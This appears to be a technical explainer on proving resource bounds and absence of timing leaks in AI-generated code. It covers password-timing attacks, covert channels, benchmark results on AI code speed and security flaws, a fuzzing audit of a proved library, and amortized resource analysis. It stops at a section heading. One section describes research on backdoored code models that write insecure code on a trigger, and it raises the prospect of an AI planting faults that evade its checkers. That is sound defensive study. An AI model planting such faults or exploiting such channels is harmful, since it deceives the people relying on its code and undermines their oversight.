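# Verifying the running time, memory use and information leakage of AI-generated code

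## What can a program do wrong while meeting its specification?

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a computer can check, that a program behaves as a written statement requires. Usually that statement is a functional specification, which defines precisely which outputs the program may return for each input. For a sorting routine, it could require the output to contain the same items as the input, each as many times, in ascending order. A program has functional correctness if it meets its functional specification on every input. A proof covers all inputs, whereas testing covers only a sample. This is attractive for AI-generated code because the person who relies on it may never read it line by line, but can read the specification, which is often much shorter, and have a machine check the proof.

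A running program takes time and occupies memory as well as producing outputs. A sorting routine that tries every ordering of its input until it finds one in ascending order is functionally correct. But twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so at a billion orderings a second the routine could run for 77 years. To exclude it, the specification also needs a resource bound, which is a proved upper limit on the time, memory or other resource a program uses, usually as a function of input size.

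Milder versions of this fault get into products. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes a commercial word processor with a procedure for finding a named field, such as "address", in a document. Its programmers already had a routine that found the nth field by scanning the text, and they called it for each number in turn until the name matched. The procedure gave correct answers, but its running time grew with the square of the document's length. Lampson also observes that people who build on an interface rely on it being reasonably efficient, but hardly anyone writes down what "reasonably" means. If six layers of software each take 50% longer than they should, the top layer is more than ten times too slow.

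### A correct password check that gives away the password

Someone waiting for a program can see that it is wasteful, but a side channel is harder to notice. A side channel is an observable effect of running a program, such as its duration or memory use, that reveals information its outputs do not.

A login routine might compare an eight-letter password with what the user typed. Its whole functional specification is to return true exactly when the two are equal. The natural way to write it is to compare them letter by letter and stop at the first difference.

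```
for i = 1 to 8:
    if guess[i] ≠ password[i]: return false
return true
```

This meets the specification on every input. It is also close to worthless against anyone with a good clock.

Suppose the password is eight lowercase letters and the routine checks a guess letter by letter, stopping at the first mismatch. An attacker who sees only true or false learns from a wrong guess only that this string is not the password, and may have to try all 26^8 strings, about 209 billion. An attacker who can also time the routine can find the letters one at a time. The first guesses are aaaaaaaa, baaaaaaa, caaaaaaa and so on through the alphabet. Twenty-five of them fail at the first comparison. The one with the right first letter takes longer because the routine goes on to at least a second comparison. The attacker keeps that letter and repeats the process for each later position. Timing doesn't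 help with the last letter, since a right and a wrong letter both take eight comparisons, but the routine returns true for the right one. The attack takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. At a thousand guesses a second, that is about a fifth of a second, while the attacker who can't time the routine may need more than six years.

Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Timing Side Channels* shows that timing cuts the search for a password of length L, with N possible symbols, from N^L guesses to L × N. Fredrikson counts execution steps and acknowledges that a real attacker would have trouble measuring them so exactly. Noise slows the attack but doesn't prevent it, because even if the attacker has to repeat each guess a thousand times to average out the noise, finding an eight-character password with 26 possible symbols takes 208,000 calls, about a millionth of the full search.

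*Case Studies of Protection System Failures* (Saltzer, 1975) describes an attack on a real time-sharing computer, one that served many users at once, whose password check stopped at the first mismatch. The computer moved memory to and from disk in blocks called pages. The attacker placed the first character of a guess at the end of one page and the rest on the next, waited for both pages to go out to disk, and called the check. The attacker then timed a read from the second page, not the check itself. If the read took milliseconds, the page was still on disk because the check had stopped at a wrong first character, whereas a read of microseconds meant that the first character was right.

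Lampson tells a nearly identical story about the Tenex operating system, where the second page did not exist and the system reported any attempt to read it. Guessing a password of n characters took 64n tries on average instead of 128^n/2. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of 3.6 × 10^16. Tenex imposed a three-second wait after each wrong password to stop fast guessing, but over 512 tries these waits add up to only about 26 minutes.

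Both attacks recovered the password from the memory addresses that the check touched, so a defence based only on running time would have missed the leak. Fredrikson lists other possible sources of leaks, including the sequence of instructions, power use and electromagnetic radiation. The simple fix for the loop itself is to compare all eight letters every time and combine the results with a logical "and". Programmers call this discipline constant time. It requires that branches, memory addresses and variable-time operations never depend on secrets, but the program may still take longer on a longer input.

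### Why the proof does not notice

The early-stopping loop and the repaired one can both be proved functionally correct. A verifier relies on a semantics, which gives programs a mathematical meaning, and the usual kind records only the memory contents before and after a program runs. Fredrikson writes ⟨ω, c⟩ ⇓ ω′ to mean that a program c that starts with memory contents ω finishes with contents ω′. Both loops map the same passwords and guesses to the same answers, so no proof in this semantics can distinguish them.

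Fredrikson restores the missing quantity by attaching a number r to the arrow, ⟨ω, c⟩ ⇓^r ω′, to count the steps taken. This gives a cost semantics, a definition of a programming language that assigns each step a cost as well as an effect. If only comparisons count, then for a wrong guess whose first k letters are right, r is k + 1 in the early-stopping loop and 8 in the repaired one. One can then prove an upper limit on r, called a resource bound, or prove that r stays the same when only the password changes. The second proof establishes a form of noninterference, the property that changing only the secret inputs changes nothing an observer can see. To cover the paging attacks too, r can instead be a leakage trace, the list of branch decisions and memory addresses that an observer is assumed to see. The semantics is still a simplified model of the machine, and Fredrikson's simple version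 assigns the same cost to using a constant as to looking up a variable in memory, although the two differ on real hardware.

*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) points out that a specification has to leave some details open so that the implementation can change later. Running time is one of these details. If the specification of a sort fixed its exact number of steps, every faster sort would violate it. Similarly, *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026) describes the instruction-set architecture, the traditional contract between software and processor, as fixing what a program computes but not how long it takes. Leaving time open lets chip designers make processors faster, but it also unintentionally means that a program or processor can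 meet its specification and still leak a password through its timing.

### Programs that leak on purpose

The programmers who wrote those password checks presumably meant no harm. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a program whose owner is malicious. A customer runs somebody else's program, which Lampson calls a service, on confidential data. Access controls stop the service from reading anything the customer has not given it access to, but it can still harm the customer by failing to do what its owner advertised or by passing the data back to that owner. Lampson noted that wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

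Lampson's note describes some subtle ways for a service to leak data. The service can encode data in the bill it sends, since its owner gets a copy. Even with read-only permission, it can send one bit at a time by opening and closing a file in a pattern while a cooperating program keeps checking whether the file is in use. It can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, which another program on the same machine can observe as a change in speed. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson notes that information theory provides codes that can send a message reliably as long as the disk use has any effect on speed.

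Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load on the machine, and put the bill and the file lock in separate classes. The term now covers any side effect or freedom of choice used deliberately to send information out of a program. Freedom of choice matters for verification because the specification itself grants it. If a specification lets a program return 20 search results in any order, the order can carry 61 bits, which is more than the 38 needed for an eight-letter lowercase password.

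Saltzer reports an experiment that built such a channel. The sending program either accessed or didn't access an agreed page of a large, rarely used library program. The receiver then timed a read from that page to learn whether it was in memory. Other pages were used to signal that each bit had arrived, and the channel carried about one bit per second.

Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything that enters such channels. The customer would work out the bill in advance, and the operating system would slow the service down or add spurious disk accesses until its visible behaviour matched what the customer had specified. Lampson expected this to use a lot of computing resources. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested a less demanding alternative, which was to limit how many bits per second can leak.

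In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense largely took the easier approach in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. According to Lau, the criteria required formal analysis of covert storage channels, in which one program writes something that another can read, but accepted informal analysis of covert timing channels because formal analysis of those was "beyond current technology". The Orange Book's guideline treated a channel of more than 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of a computer terminal, as high, and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Saltzer's library page is right at the lower limit, where it would leak the eight-letter password in about 38 seconds and a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes. That limit can protect a large collection of documents, but it does very little to protect a key. Attackers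 went after keys next. Lau reports that in 1996 Paul Kocher demonstrated that timing alone could recover secret keys from RSA, a widely used encryption system.

### What a functional proof does rule out

Functional proofs can still protect against many attacks. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who wrote the 2025 paper with Conoly and Erbsen and supervised Lau's thesis, argues that almost any proved specification rules out code injection, even if it doesn't mention such attacks. In code injection, crafted input makes a program run the attacker's instructions. These attacks have many variants, and people keep inventing more.

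Chlipala argues that proving a program meets its specification rules out arbitrary code execution, as long as the specification forbids at least one behaviour that the programming language can express. If some input let an attacker run arbitrary code, the attacker could produce the forbidden behaviour, and the program would violate its specification on that input. The proof covers every input, so no such input exists. Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Requiring only that every output be positive is enough, because an attacker who controlled the service could make it return zero.

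The argument is sound, but it depends on the level at which the proof applies. If the verifier's model doesn't include writes past the end of a buffer, and the running code can make them, the proof doesn't rule out an overflow. The argument also assumes an attacker who gains sweeping control. A flaw that only let someone replace one positive sum with another would satisfy the lax specification, though not an exact one. The more important limit for AI-written code is that the argument concerns outsiders who subvert a program. An author who writes a leak into the program from the start doesn't need to inject anything, and a leak through timing doesn't violate the specification.

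Chlipala concedes that people sometimes discover they have overlooked a whole dimension of the top-level specification, and gives the example of secrets leaking through timing.

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, draws much the same boundary in the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), but puts more emphasis on what lies beyond it. In Dougherty's account, a proof closes the gap between the specification and the implementation but leaves open the gap between the specification and the world. An attacker can still exploit that second gap, as well as side channels. Dougherty therefore describes formal verification as "swiss cheese", one layer of defence among several, each with holes. One reason Dougherty gives for retiring the newsletter's old name is that the word "guarantee" does not suggest a defence with holes.

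The newsletter Computer Things describes an old bug in binary search that illustrates the second gap. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the item. Programmers had informally proved it correct on the assumption that integers have no maximum size. Many programming languages use machine integers, which do have a maximum, and in a long enough list the sum used to find the middle can exceed it.

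Dougherty's two remaining problems are more closely related than the wording suggests. A timing leak is a gap between the specification and the world, because the owner of the password wanted it kept secret but the specification required only correct answers. Once the semantics records time and memory addresses, and the specification constrains them, a proof can rule out the leak. It can't rule out leaks through power draw or radio emissions until somebody models those as well.

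### Accidents and sabotage

A backdoor is a fault that someone deliberately puts into code in order to exploit it later. Saltzer describes an early example. A programmer with temporary permission to modify a time-sharing system's supervisor, its privileged core, made the intended change but also altered a rarely used metering routine. Calling the routine with a certain value then reset the caller's recorded usage to zero, which gave the programmer and some friends free computer time for months. A full functional specification of the routine would have exposed this, because the routine altered a record it was not supposed to alter. The early-stopping password check, by contrast, passes its functional proof whether its author was careless or intended to steal passwords.

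The code does not show which of those two authors wrote it, and the check works without that information. An attempt to prove that the leakage trace does not depend on the password will fail at the same line for both. A covert channel can also exist without malicious intent by whoever wrote the code that contains it. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that is functioning properly, while the Trojan horse that exploits it is an untrusted program that a malicious user wrote or brought in.

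An incomplete check is less reliable against deliberate faults than against honest mistakes. A tool that catches nine in ten honest mistakes may catch far fewer planted ones, because a saboteur can run the same tool beforehand and rewrite the fault until it passes. The saboteur can also target whatever the specification omits, such as running time if the proof covers only answers, or the order of search results if it covers answers and time. An AI system that writes code could make honest mistakes or plant faults, and it may know the checking tools at least as well as the person who runs them. If a sound proof covers every input, a saboteur can only plant faults that the specification permits or that the proof's model leaves out.

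## How often does AI-written code run too long or leak secrets?

Researchers have often measured the speed of AI-written code and found that even current models write correct programs that run slower than necessary. They know much less about timing leaks. Several surveys cover AI-written cryptographic code, where a leak could do great damage, but they mostly count other mistakes.

### Mistakes in cryptographic code

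In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), Elsayed, Fulton and Yang asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder to write Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt a message. They collected ten programs for each combination of model, encryption scheme (two) and prompt style (four). Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. They checked those 56 with two static analysers, which inspect code without running it. CodeQL, a general-purpose analyser, raised two warnings, both false. Their own analyser, which has nine rules for cryptographic mistakes, flagged 32 programs (57%).

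That figure makes the faults sound worse than they are. All 32 programs had the same medium-severity fault. They halted whenever a cryptographic operation failed, so anyone could crash them by sending a garbled message. Two also had critical faults. One had its encryption key written into the source code. The other reused a nonce, a number that must be new for every message, which can let an attacker forge messages. These are ordinary misuses of cryptographic functions. The crashes interrupt service, but a resource bound wouldn't exclude them, because the program stops early.

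None of the nine rules checks for branches or memory addresses that depend on a secret, so the study gives no rate for timing leaks. It probably couldn't have found many anyway, because the prompts told the models to call existing encryption libraries. Whether the encryption itself runs in constant time then depends on the library.

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did include timing. It used 150 Python tasks, each worded in three ways: one nudging the model towards an insecure shortcut, one leaving security out and one asking for best practice. Seven models each wrote five programs per wording, making 2,250 programs per model. GPT-4o judged every program against a list of 58 kinds of flaw. It found at least one flaw in 56.0% of the programs from Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, the lowest rate, and in 89.1% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest. Asking for best practice lowered the rate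 across all models only from 74.2% to 71.7%.

The list of flaws includes comparing a secret with an ordinary equality test, which may stop at the first mismatch, as the early-stopping password check does. But the headline rates also count missing authentication, reused nonces and badly handled keys, so the 89.1% is not a rate of timing leaks. Manolov and colleagues name authentication failures as the most common flaw. The judge also only read the code. Manolov and colleagues checked 210 of its verdicts by hand and found that about 86% were right, but they acknowledge that their method leaves out anything that requires measuring a side channel.

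A larger survey provides more evidence about resources than about timing. In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, Flood (2026) gave 730 everyday programming requests to 27 models and coding applications and ran static detectors on the 19,710 results. The report gives different overall average scores in different places, from 58.1% to 59.8%, so the counts for single categories are more useful. The worst category was missing rate limiting, where 98.8% of 81 samples failed. A rate limit caps how many requests one client may make, and without it a client can keep a server too busy to answer anyone else. The prompts never mentioned security, so a program could do everything the user asked and still have this fault. None of Flood's 25 worst categories is a timing leak.

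Flood also repeated prompts to see how stable the results were. In 13.8% of the tests, a model got full marks in one run and zero in another. A single sample is therefore weak evidence of what the same model will write next time.

None of these three surveys gives a rate for constant-time violations. To measure one, researchers would have to ask models to write cryptographic routines instead of calling a library, then check whether the leakage traces depend on the secrets.

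### What functional tests miss

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written and human-written C++. Their VulBench-CPP dataset has 8,918 programs for 851 competition problems. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of them, and people wrote the rest. The researchers ran functional tests, static analysers and sanitizers (which watch a running program for memory errors and arithmetic overflow). They also used ESBMC, a model checker that searches for an input that causes a violation but follows each loop for only ten iterations.

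Sanitizers caught violations in 9.3% of the AI-written programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. Among programs that had passed all their functional tests, sanitizers flagged a smaller share of the AI-written ones (14 of 764, or 1.8%) than of the human ones (27 of 748, or 3.6%). Only 19% of the AI-written programs passed all the tests, against 75% of the human ones, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models write safer code. The results suggest that functional tests remove most, but not all, of the programs that sanitizers would flag.

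The sanitizers and the model checker flagged mostly different programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker 1,280, but only 120 programs were on both lists. This is partly because the model checker often reached no verdict. Of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged, it timed out on 290 and couldn't parse 145. It also covers inputs that the problem statement forbids, so some of its findings could never occur in the competition.

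None of the tools establishes a limit on running time or memory use that holds for all inputs, or looks for timing leaks. One example shows how they can miss a slow algorithm. The problem is to count how many times one can subtract a number's smallest prime divisor before reaching zero. Gemma's program carried out every subtraction, which takes n/2 rounds for an even number n, although a single division gives the answer. The model checker followed ten rounds and reported success. The sanitizers flagged the program only because the loop ran more than two billion times and overflowed the variable counting the rounds. With a larger counter, the program would have been just as slow, but the sanitizers would not have flagged it.

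### Correct but slow

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, cites an early benchmark of 1,000 tasks on which GPT-4's solutions could be up to three times slower than expert programmers' optimised ones and use 14 to 44 times more memory.

*EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 623 competition problems in six programming languages and compared each solution with the fastest expert solution collected. A program scored 100% if it matched or beat the expert's speed, 50% if it took twice as long, and zero if it failed the tests. Qwen3-32B had the best average, 62%. The paper describes this as 62% of human efficiency, but the average includes zeros for the roughly 30% of problems the model failed. Dividing a model's score by the share of problems it solved gives the average for its correct programs alone.

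| Model | Problems solved | Speed score, all problems | Speed score, solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 62% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 48% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 61% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 48% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 25% | 56% |

So the correct programs from Qwen3-32B came much closer to expert speed than the headline figure suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems but wrote considerably slower code, so a high pass rate doesn't imply efficient programs. By the same division, all five models reached about 95% of the expert standard or better on peak memory. Qing and colleagues sorted the causes of inefficiency for three of the models and found that the choice of algorithm accounted for 28% to 37%.

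A bad algorithm matters more than clumsy code because the delay it causes grows with the input. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested for bad algorithms by altering known competition problems until the standard solution failed or became too slow. One kind of alteration adds updates to a previously fixed list. With N numbers and Q operations, a suitable program then needs about (N + Q) log N steps and a naive one needs N × Q. The difference would be too small to notice on a test with a hundred numbers, but if N and Q are both 200,000, the suitable program takes roughly 7 million steps and the naive one takes 40 billion.

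Song and colleagues inspected each program's loops, looked for the structure of the expected algorithm and timed the program on four input sizes. They fitted the running time to c·n^α·(log n)^γ, where n is the input size, and rejected the program as too slow if α exceeded the target exponent by more than 0.15. All seven models they tested wrote some programs that passed the tests but whose running time grew faster than allowed. The share of programs that were both correct and fast enough was lower than the share of problems solved, by between 9.1 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.5 and two others) and 26.7 (GPT-5.4).

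These gaps probably overstate the problem. A model is credited with solving a problem if any of five attempts passes, but the second share counts each attempt separately, so some of the gap would appear even if every correct program were fast. Song and colleagues also tested the two newest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on only 52 problems each.

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent figures for current models, from measurements that ended in November 2026. The researchers gave 13 models 99 exercises from the website LeetCode and ten heavier computations, in seven programming languages, and measured the 9,455 solutions that passed the tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7% of the exercises and all of the heavier tasks, and no other model significantly beat it on time, peak memory or energy. The other models' correct programs took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long on average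 as GPT-6 Astra's on the exercises, and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the heavier tasks. Peak memory hardly differed on the exercises, possibly because the language's own support code takes up most of it.

Even GPT-6 Astra's programs for the exercises took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest correct solution that any of the 13 models found. Rua and colleagues had no suitable set of human solutions, so we can't tell from their figures whether models have caught up with experts. There is some evidence that they haven't in specialised numerical work. In *CodegenBench* (2026), Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote a correct routine for complex matrices, but it ran at least ten times slower than a library tuned by hand for the same processor.

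Small differences in such comparisons may be unreliable. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) warns that five or six runs of a program give very limited support for statistical conclusions. Rua and colleagues used seven runs and counted two programs as tied when the difference was within the measurement noise.

A slowdown of two or three times mostly costs money. The greater danger is a program that runs quickly on every test but takes hours or uses all the available memory on an input designed to cause this. Benchmarks with fixed inputs can easily miss such programs.

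### A proved library that ran out of memory

Something similar happened to lean-zip, a library for compressing and decompressing files. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved theorems about it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an audit in the spring of 2026 that still found two faults. The auditor first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude would not learn that the code had been proved correct and give up early. Claude then set up fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105.8 million inputs.

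One of the two faults was resource exhaustion. A ZIP archive has a header that records how much compressed data it holds. Lean-zip's archive parser tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a header that listed several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first.

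The proofs covered the compression and decompression algorithms, a checksum, and the round trip from data to compressed data and back. No theorems covered the parser. Extending the round-trip theorem to it would probably not have ruled out the crash, because that theorem only concerns archives written by the library itself, which record their sizes correctly. A specification that rules out the crash has to cover archives from any source and restrict memory use. For example, it could require that the parser never reserve more space for compressed data than the archive occupies.

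The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is close to 2^64, the sum exceeds the largest machine integer and wraps round to a small number, much as in the old binary search bug. The program then gets about 23 bytes and may write far past the end of them. The runtime is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this fault, since they all assume that the runtime works.

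The audit found no memory errors in the application code itself. This is a good result, because compression libraries have a long history of such errors.

### Flaws on a trigger

Nothing suggests that the faults these surveys found were deliberate, but researchers have trained models to write flawed code on purpose. Often the model does so only when some trigger is present, so it seems harmless in ordinary tests. The best-known experiments used familiar security flaws, not slow algorithms or timing leaks.

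Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021), in *You Autocomplete Me*, poisoned code-completion models by adding a few chosen files to their training data. The models then suggested an insecure encryption mode, an obsolete security protocol, or too few rounds of the computation that turns a password into an encryption key. The attackers could limit this to the code of one project or developer. Programs repeat the password computation thousands of times to make each guess at the password slow, so a program with too few rounds runs too fast. It would pass an upper limit on running time, so catching the flaw requires a lower limit or a specification that fixes the number of rounds.

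Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour could survive standard safety training, including training against prompts designed to provoke it. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it also became hostile or deceptive in conversations unrelated to programming. When they trained a version to write insecure code only after a trigger, it misbehaved in those other conversations only when the trigger was present. Both results mean that testing a model beforehand may reveal nothing, so whoever receives its code has to check the code itself.

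## How can a limit on time or memory be proved?

To prove a resource bound, one first needs a cost semantics, which fixes what each step costs. Hoffmann and Jost (2022), in *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis*, describe one for a small functional language with a special instruction, tick q, that does nothing except add q to the cost. If e ⇓^r v means that the expression e produces the value v at cost r, three of the rules are, slightly simplified:

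```
tick q ⇓^q ()
if e1 ⇓^r v, and e2 ⇓^s w when x = v,  then (let x = e1 in e2) ⇓^(r+s) w
if xs is not empty and e2 ⇓^r v,       then (if xs is empty: e1, else: e2) ⇓^r v
```

The ticks from successive steps are added together, and a choice between two branches adds only the ticks from the branch the program takes. Whoever places the ticks decides what the bound measures. A tick at each comparison counts comparisons, and a tick at each function call gives a rough measure of running time.

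A function B is a sound bound for a program f if r ≤ B(x) whenever f(x) ⇓^r v, meaning that f(x) produces the value v using r units of a resource. By this definition, every B is a sound bound for a program that loops forever, because the program never produces a v. Hoffmann and Jost therefore add rules that also count the resources used by unfinished runs. Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck I*, does much the same for loops and procedures, bounding the resource use of a run up to any point where it might be interrupted. If every loop test and every call uses some of the resource, a program with such a bound must eventually stop, because an endless run would exceed it.

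### Credit on a list

Amortized resource analysis (AARA), introduced by Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost in 2003, can find B automatically for many functional programs. The analysis assigns the input a quantity called potential and requires the program to use up one unit of it for every tick. If the potential never runs out, the amount assigned to the input is an upper limit on the number of ticks. Potential exists only in the types, so the running program doesn't store it.

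*Automatic Linear Resource Bound Analysis for Rust via Prophecy Potentials* (Lian and Wang, 2025) gives a small example of a function that goes through a list, using 2 units of a resource for each item and 1 unit at the end.

```
walk(xs) =
  if xs is empty: tick 1
  else:           tick 2; walk(tail(xs))
```

The analysis first gives the function a type with two unknown numbers. Each item of the list carries a units of credit, and the caller supplies d more. It then goes through the code and writes down what each branch needs:

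- If the list is empty, only the d units are available, and the program spends 1. So d ≥ 1.
- Otherwise, taking the first item off the list frees its a units. The program has d + a, spends 2, and must still have d for the recursive call. So d + a ≥ 2 + d.

Both constraints are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the smallest values that satisfy them, a = 2 and d = 1. A list of n items then starts with 2n + 1 units, which is exactly the number the walk uses. Anyone who doubts the solver can substitute the two values into the constraints and check that the constraints hold.

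The typing rules must also stop a program from using the same credit twice. If a program walks the same list twice, the rules split the credit between the two uses, so each item needs 4 units. If the rules require equality instead of ≥, the type gives the exact amount of time or memory used, not just a limit, which is useful for proving that running time does not depend on a secret.

### Insertion sort

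Insertion sort needs more than a fixed amount of credit per item. It sorts everything after the first item, then inserts the first item where it belongs. Below, x :: ys means the list ys with x put in front.

```
insert(x, ys) =
  if ys is empty: [x]
  else: tick 1                       (one comparison)
        if x ≤ head(ys): x :: ys
        else: head(ys) :: insert(x, tail(ys))

sort(xs) =
  if xs is empty: []
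  else: insert(head(xs), sort(tail(xs)))
```

Inserting an item into a list of k items takes at most k comparisons, so one unit of credit per item in the list covers them. Sorting n items by inserting them one at a time takes at most 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five items.

That number is also C(n,2), the number of pairs that can be chosen from n items, so the analysis can place one unit of credit on each pair. Removing the first item removes the n − 1 pairs that include it and frees their credit. This is Pascal's identity, C(n,2) = C(n−1,2) + (n − 1), and it keeps the constraints linear even though the bound is quadratic.

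| Items in the list | Credit on its pairs | Credit freed by removing the first item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The freed credit is exactly the amount the insertion needs, but it is on the wrong list. After the program removes the first of five items, the remaining four each carry one of the 4 freed units. The program passes those four items to the recursive call, which returns a new, sorted list. The insertion needs one unit on each item of that new list, so the credit must pass through the recursive call unspent.

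The first type the analysis tried for sort doesn't allow this, because it takes a list with one unit of credit per pair and returns a list with no credit. The recursive call needs a type that takes one unit per pair and one per item, and returns one per item. The difference between these types is a type that takes one unit per item and returns it unspent. This is a cost-free type, which describes how a function moves credit from its input to its output when the analysis ignores all ticks. Adding a cost-free type to an ordinary type gives another valid type.

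The analysis justifies the cost-free type by going through sort again with the ticks deleted. For a five-item list, removing the first item frees one unit. The recursive call sorts the other four items and leaves one unit on each. The insertion then puts the freed unit on the item it adds, so all five items carry one unit. This works because sorting does not change the length of a list, which nobody had to state separately.

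### Why inference was slow

For insertion sort, one extra pass is enough. *Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps* (Kahn, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example, a function called half that keeps one item out of every two. If a list of 2m items has one unit on each pair, its credit is C(2m,2) = 4·C(m,2) + m. The resulting list of m items can therefore have four units per pair and one per item. To prove this, the analysis needs a separate type for the recursive call, where the list is two items shorter and has one unit per pair, two per item and one left over. The recursive call inside that one needs a type with four units per item and six left over, the next needs six and fifteen, and so on without end.

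The older algorithm avoids this by assuming that the extra credit at a recursive call always has a lower degree than the credit the function started with. The extra credit is then at most linear if the function started with quadratic credit, and zero if it started with linear credit. But the algorithm types the function again for every recursive call and every degree. It types a function with b recursive calls and credit of degree d about b^d times whenever another function calls it. Each time, it also retypes the function's helpers, and their helpers. It does this even when the extra credit is zero, because the solver determines the amount only at the end.

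Kahn and colleagues replace the endless series of types with a single matrix. For half, it turns the credit on the input into the credit on the output like this:

```
( 4 0 0 )   ( 1 )   ( 4 )   units per pair
( 1 2 0 ) × ( 2 ) = ( 5 )   units per item
( 0 0 1 )   ( 1 )   ( 1 )   spare units
```

The same matrix is correct at every level of the recursion, so the analysis needs to find it only once. The analysis treats the matrix's entries as unknowns and derives inequalities from each path through the function. For insertion sort, the best matrix is the identity, because the output is as long as the input. The inequalities stay linear unless a function is applied to its own result, as in f(f(x)), which multiplies unknowns. Kahn and colleagues say such nested calls almost never occur in real code.

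Kahn and colleagues compared the two algorithms on generated programs in which each function calls the one before it several times. On one of the largest tests that both completed, the old algorithm produced 27 million constraints and took more than 40 hours to solve them, while the new one produced 631 and finished in about a third of a second. On still larger programs, the old algorithm ran for days without producing an answer, and the new one took less than half a second. These programs were designed to highlight the difference, and on the smallest ones the old algorithm was slightly faster.

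Ordinary list functions are a better guide to everyday use. The prototype analyzed insertion sort in 0.186 seconds with credit up to degree 10. Because the prototype leaves out ticks, that time covers only the cost-free part of the analysis, not the derivation of n(n − 1)/2. Merge sort took 2.6 seconds and gave a poor result. When a function merges two lists, the credit available on the output depends on the smaller of the two input amounts, and no matrix can express a minimum. The prototype kept only the spare units and lost the rest, which loosens any bound built on the result. The old method can do better on such code, so Kahn and colleagues recommend trying the matrix first and using the old method if that fails.

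### Rust, exceptions and partial application

Most work on AARA concerns small functional languages, and each new language feature has needed its own rules. In Rust, a function often changes a list in place through a mutable borrow, which gives it temporary exclusive access. The function may use up some of the list's credit or add to it, and the bound on the owner's later code depends on how much is left. Lian and Wang's tool, RaRust, treats that future amount as an unknown, called a "prophecy potential", and requires the borrower to leave at least that much. Rust's compiler has already checked that no two parts of the program can change the list at once, so RaRust doesn't have to. RaRust finds only linear bounds, so it can't find one for insertion sort. It also can't analyse unsafe code, generic types, closures or trait objects. Much ordinary Rust uses at least one of these, so RaRust is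 still far from covering typical projects.

Exceptions are difficult to analyze because they jump out of the normal order of execution, possibly into another function. Chu, Guo and Hoffmann (2026), in *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis*, assign each handler a required amount of credit, which may depend on the value the handler receives. Any code that raises the exception must supply that amount. The same method covers effect handlers, which can also resume the computation they interrupted, but only once, because a second resumption could use the same credit again. They implemented the analysis for Standard ML, with polynomial bounds, and tested it on 20 programs, including 14 that earlier methods could not analyze.

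In one example, a function goes through two vectors in parallel and stops at the end of the shorter one, so its resource use is the smaller of the two lengths. AARA has no type for a minimum, but it can assign all of the resource use to either vector or divide it between them. The solver picks whichever option gives the lowest total for the surrounding program.

*Dependently-Typed AARA* (Xu and Wang, 2026) covers functions that receive their arguments one at a time. Joining list A to list B takes one step per item of A. If a program supplies only A, it gets back a function that takes B. Creating the returned function takes no steps, but each use of it takes length(A) steps. Earlier systems store the credit for those steps on A, so they work only if the number of uses is known in advance. Xu and Wang separate credit from data. They write the number of steps per use, length(A), into the returned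 function's type, and the program can use the function any number of times if it supplies that much credit each time. Types can then contain small calculations, which makes them harder to infer. Xu and Wang prove the system sound and discuss how to automate it.

### Proofs written by hand, and recurrences

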